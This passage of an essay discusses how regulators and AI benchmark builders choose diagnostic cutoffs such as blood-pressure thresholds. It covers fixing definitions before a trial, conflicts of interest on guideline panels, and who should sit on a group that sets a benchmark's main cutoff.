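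### Products approved under one definition

Regulators have good reason to insist on one definition. Apple's sensitivity and specificity goals would have meant little if the company could have decided after the trial who counted as hypertensive. A product's main claim should therefore use one cutoff that the company fixes before the trial.

The company can still report results at another cutoff in a second table. A hospital in Madrid that is considering an American product needs to know how the product performs at 140/90, and a company that has kept its trial data can calculate this without running another trial. If a guideline changes after approval, the original result should remain on record with its date, next to a rescored one. The regulator decides separately whether the new figures justify changing the product's label.

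### Who should choose the main cutoff

Whoever chooses the main cutoff has considerable influence, because it gets most of the attention. A benchmark's builders could adopt the guideline that the model's intended users follow, which is easy to defend for a product meant for American clinics. A benchmark with users in many countries has no obvious default, so its builders could let each user select a country before showing a ranking.

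Following a guideline means relying on the panel that wrote it, and Moynihan and colleagues found in 2013 that industry ties are common on such panels. In 2019, Moynihan, Brodersen and colleagues proposed that family doctors lead panels that also include disease specialists, social scientists and representatives of the public, and that no member have financial ties to industry. Specialists with such ties could give evidence but not take part in decisions. The 2019 group also suggested treating disputed diagnostic limits as "thresholds for discussion" between doctors and patients.

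Twelve of the 13 people behind this proposal are family doctors, so they are recommending their own profession for the leading role. They acknowledge that the evidence for it is not yet mature. They argue that family doctors see many of the healthy people whom a wider definition turns into patients, while specialists mostly see those who became seriously ill.

Doctors may draw the line differently from other people. Tikkinen and colleagues describe a survey that asked members of the public, doctors, nurses and members of parliament which of 60 conditions were diseases. Only 12, including diabetes and pneumonia, were called diseases by at least 80% of respondents, and doctors were more likely than the public to call a condition a disease. The survey did not ask about numerical cutoffs, so it does not show that patients would prefer a glucose limit of 110 to one of 100. Tikkinen and colleagues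 want patients on guideline panels but caution against relying on their views alone, because advertising and the prospect of compensation can influence patients.

Payers, such as insurers and health services, also have a stake in the cutoff. Kawtharany and colleagues include them among the people who need a clear definition, and they can supply cost figures that a panel lacks. But a payer may save money in the short term if fewer people qualify for treatment, just as a drug company gains if more do. Payers should therefore provide evidence but not have the deciding vote.

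A small advisory group could choose a benchmark's main cutoff before anyone sees a model's results. It should include family doctors who would have to act on the alerts and patients who have lived with the diagnosis, because those patients know the worry, appointments and side effects it can bring. Developers whose models will appear in the ranking should have no vote. The group would publish its reasons and its members' interests. If some members preferred another guideline's cutoff, the group would add it to the list of comparisons.
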